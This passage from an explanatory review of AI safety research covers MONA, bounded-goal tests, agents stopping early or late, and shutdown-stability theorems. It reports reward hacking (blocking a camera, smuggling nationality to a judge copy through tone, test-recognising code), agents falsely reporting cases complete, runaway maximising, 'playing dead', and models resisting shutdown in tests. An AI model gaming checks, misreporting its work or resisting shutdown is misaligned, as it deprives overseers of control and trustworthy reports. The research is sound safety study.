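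The third setting was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected the box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a second box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training produced this cheat 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

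A theorem in the MONA paper shows that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence its present reward and the judge's approval, but not later states or rewards. Training therefore gives it no reason to keep running to collect more reward later. Whether it stops when the job is done depends largely on the judge. If the judge always approves of one more check, the agent will learn to keep checking.

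The judge also has to predict consequences without observing them. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the final decision. The cheating returned, as the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to this copy through the tone of the summary.

MONA lowers performance because the agent won't learn good strategies that the judge can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can probably still detect and correct their cheating. MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers.

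A good judge may be hard to build. Heath trained one from examples, and in the best run the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the cheat, so the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that the judge works.

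Even with a perfect judge, one-step training does not guarantee a one-step goal. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only removes the incentive for multi-step cheating that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. If developers have also given the model a "character", it may pursue long plans that this training never rewarded.

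### Keeping to a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to a bounded goal when a prompt describes one. The study ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks, with ten runs per model on each task. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the model could see its full history of actions and rewards.

In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. It got 1 point for each unit it added, but at every step it lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target if the quantity was more than 10 units away. Both models mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, both models showed a pattern of pushing one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly and then added more and more of the second quantity:

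| Step | Amount added | Distance above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 33 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

The model could have stopped adding at any time, but at step 99 it was still adding. It gained 325 points for what it added and lost 109,840 for being above the target.

Another task had two totals that could grow without limit. Each further unit earned less reward, and a gap between the totals brought a penalty. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced them for several steps, then put everything into the first total from step 11 to the end. Telling the models to balance the totals helped, but some runs still failed.

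Pihlakas and Kuriakose published no failure rates, so it is hard to say exactly how often this happened. Some runs succeeded to the end, and many went well for tens of steps before failing. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models that had started to maximise usually did not recover.

The researchers suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, or may simply copy patterns in their own earlier answers. Copying seems to explain the run in the table well, since the amounts often rose by exactly five from one large addition to the next. If so, the model had no hidden goal of piling up the second quantity, though the result was the same as if it had. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would fail. But it does show that a model can handle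 a bounded goal correctly for forty steps and then abandon it, a failure that a short test would miss.

### Do current agents stop when they are done?

Most language-model agents decide for themselves when to finish. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 frameworks, which are software for running a model in a loop. In many of them, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools or issues a special command, with a turn limit in case it does neither. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, the agents ended 72% to 96% of attempts themselves with a "done" command, depending on the model and the software around it.

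Agents often keep working long after they have solved a task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied five models fixing software bugs. They saved the code after every step and later checked it with the official tests, which the agents never saw. In successful runs on one set of Python tasks, the median share of steps taken after the first correct fix was 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for an open model called Laguna-XS.2.

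The agents spent about half to two-thirds of these extra steps checking their work, much like the broomstick with its full cauldron, though the agents did stop. Some checking was sensible, because they couldn't know whether their fix would pass the official tests. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent kept working, broke the fix and submitted code that failed.

Agents also stop too soon. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long cases on behalf of patients, most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped, not because it ran out of actions. The agents often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't.

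Keeping to a set time is a separate skill. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for anywhere from about a minute to 60 hours, but didn't force them to stop on time. The last column of the table shows how much longer each agent worked on the same task when the requested time was 16 times longer.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Too early | Too late | Increase in working time |
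|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to work. That might suit an owner who wants it to stop when the task is done, but not one who needs it off by midnight. Astra kept much closer to the requested time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish early and then slept. Sleeping wastes the owner's time, but is probably safer than tinkering with work that is already correct.

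The lateness figures need careful interpretation because the agents were told to work for a "full" period, so one that ran slightly over was still following its instructions. An instruction to stop by a certain time might give better results, but an owner who needs an agent off by midnight shouldn't rely on a request alone.

Agents struggle to stop on time partly because they don't know how much time has passed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiating a job offer nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in seconds, they often did much better if told how much time was left. Training can also help. *Timely Machine* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to work within a time budget. When the researchers cut the budget by a quarter, this model checked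 the remaining time and finished more tasks on time than a comparable model without the training.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) has a separate program, rather than the agent, decide when the agent may stop. When the agent claims it has finished, the program checks the claim against the task's requirements and a record of what the agent did. If any check fails, the agent has to continue. This protects against stopping too early, but an agent that can never satisfy the checker could keep running too long, so the designer would still need a hard limit.

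Unlike the original gold miner, these agents usually end their own runs, but that doesn't show that they have bounded goals. An agent might stop because it has learned that work normally ends with a summary, and this habit could fail in an unfamiliar job. Some language models have also resisted shutdown in tests when it would have interrupted their work.

### Small changes in the surroundings

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* proves two theorems about whether an agent that shuts down reliably in tests will still do so when its surroundings change slightly. In the paper's model, shutdown is a state the agent can't leave.

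The first covers agents that come close to maximising a known reward. Suppose that every policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible shuts down within $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar world, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best shuts down within $N+1$ steps on average. Two worlds are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same rewards and nearly the same chances of leading to similar states.

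The theorem also requires that no other state be almost identical to being off. Suppose the miner's off switch in the new world only puts it to sleep, with a one-in-a-million chance each hour of waking up and digging again. The two worlds are extremely similar, but in the new one the miner never shuts down for good, which the paper calls "playing dead".

A designer could reduce this danger by making sleep score much worse than being off. The shutdown timer's penalty should do that, as long as its definition of shutdown counts a sleeping agent as still running.

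The second theorem covers a fixed model, such as a language model that has finished training. It represents the model's inputs as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs move away from those in the tests. This theorem suits current systems better because it doesn't require knowing what goal the model has learned.

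Both theorems give weaker guarantees than a deadline. The changes they allow may be too small to matter in practice, and the agent may do harm or resist for a while before it shuts down. Shutdown can also take much longer than the average. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down at each step takes 1,000 steps on average, but has a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 steps and a 5% chance after 3,000.

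The first theorem also assumes that the agent pursues the reward the designer knows about. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. For example, a proof about the training reward wouldn't apply to a miner that learned to value gold from any date.

### Which designs exist outside theory

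Researchers have trained or simulated versions of several designs, mostly in small worlds.

| Design | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Goals with a set point | Rewards for simple learning agents, and prompts for language models |
| Satisficer | A simulated learner that chooses between slot machines |
| Quantilizer | Neural networks that copy human players in three simulated tasks |
| Aspiration-based agent | Preliminary agents that learned to meet a target for one quantity |
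| One-step horizon | MONA, with language models and in a grid world |
| Shutdown timer | A proof |
| Shutdown-seeking agent | Philosophical arguments, and theorems about ideal agents |
| Utility indifference | Proofs and small worked examples |
| Neutrality about shutdown time | Agents in grid worlds and language models, with partial success |

The shutdown timer looks like the easiest of the untrained designs to try. A developer could train two small agents on the same task, varying the deadline from run to run and penalising only one of them for running late. The developer would then test both in an unfamiliar world where there is still reward to collect after the deadline. If the penalised agent shuts down and the other keeps working, training has produced at least some of the behaviour that has been proved for an optimal agent.
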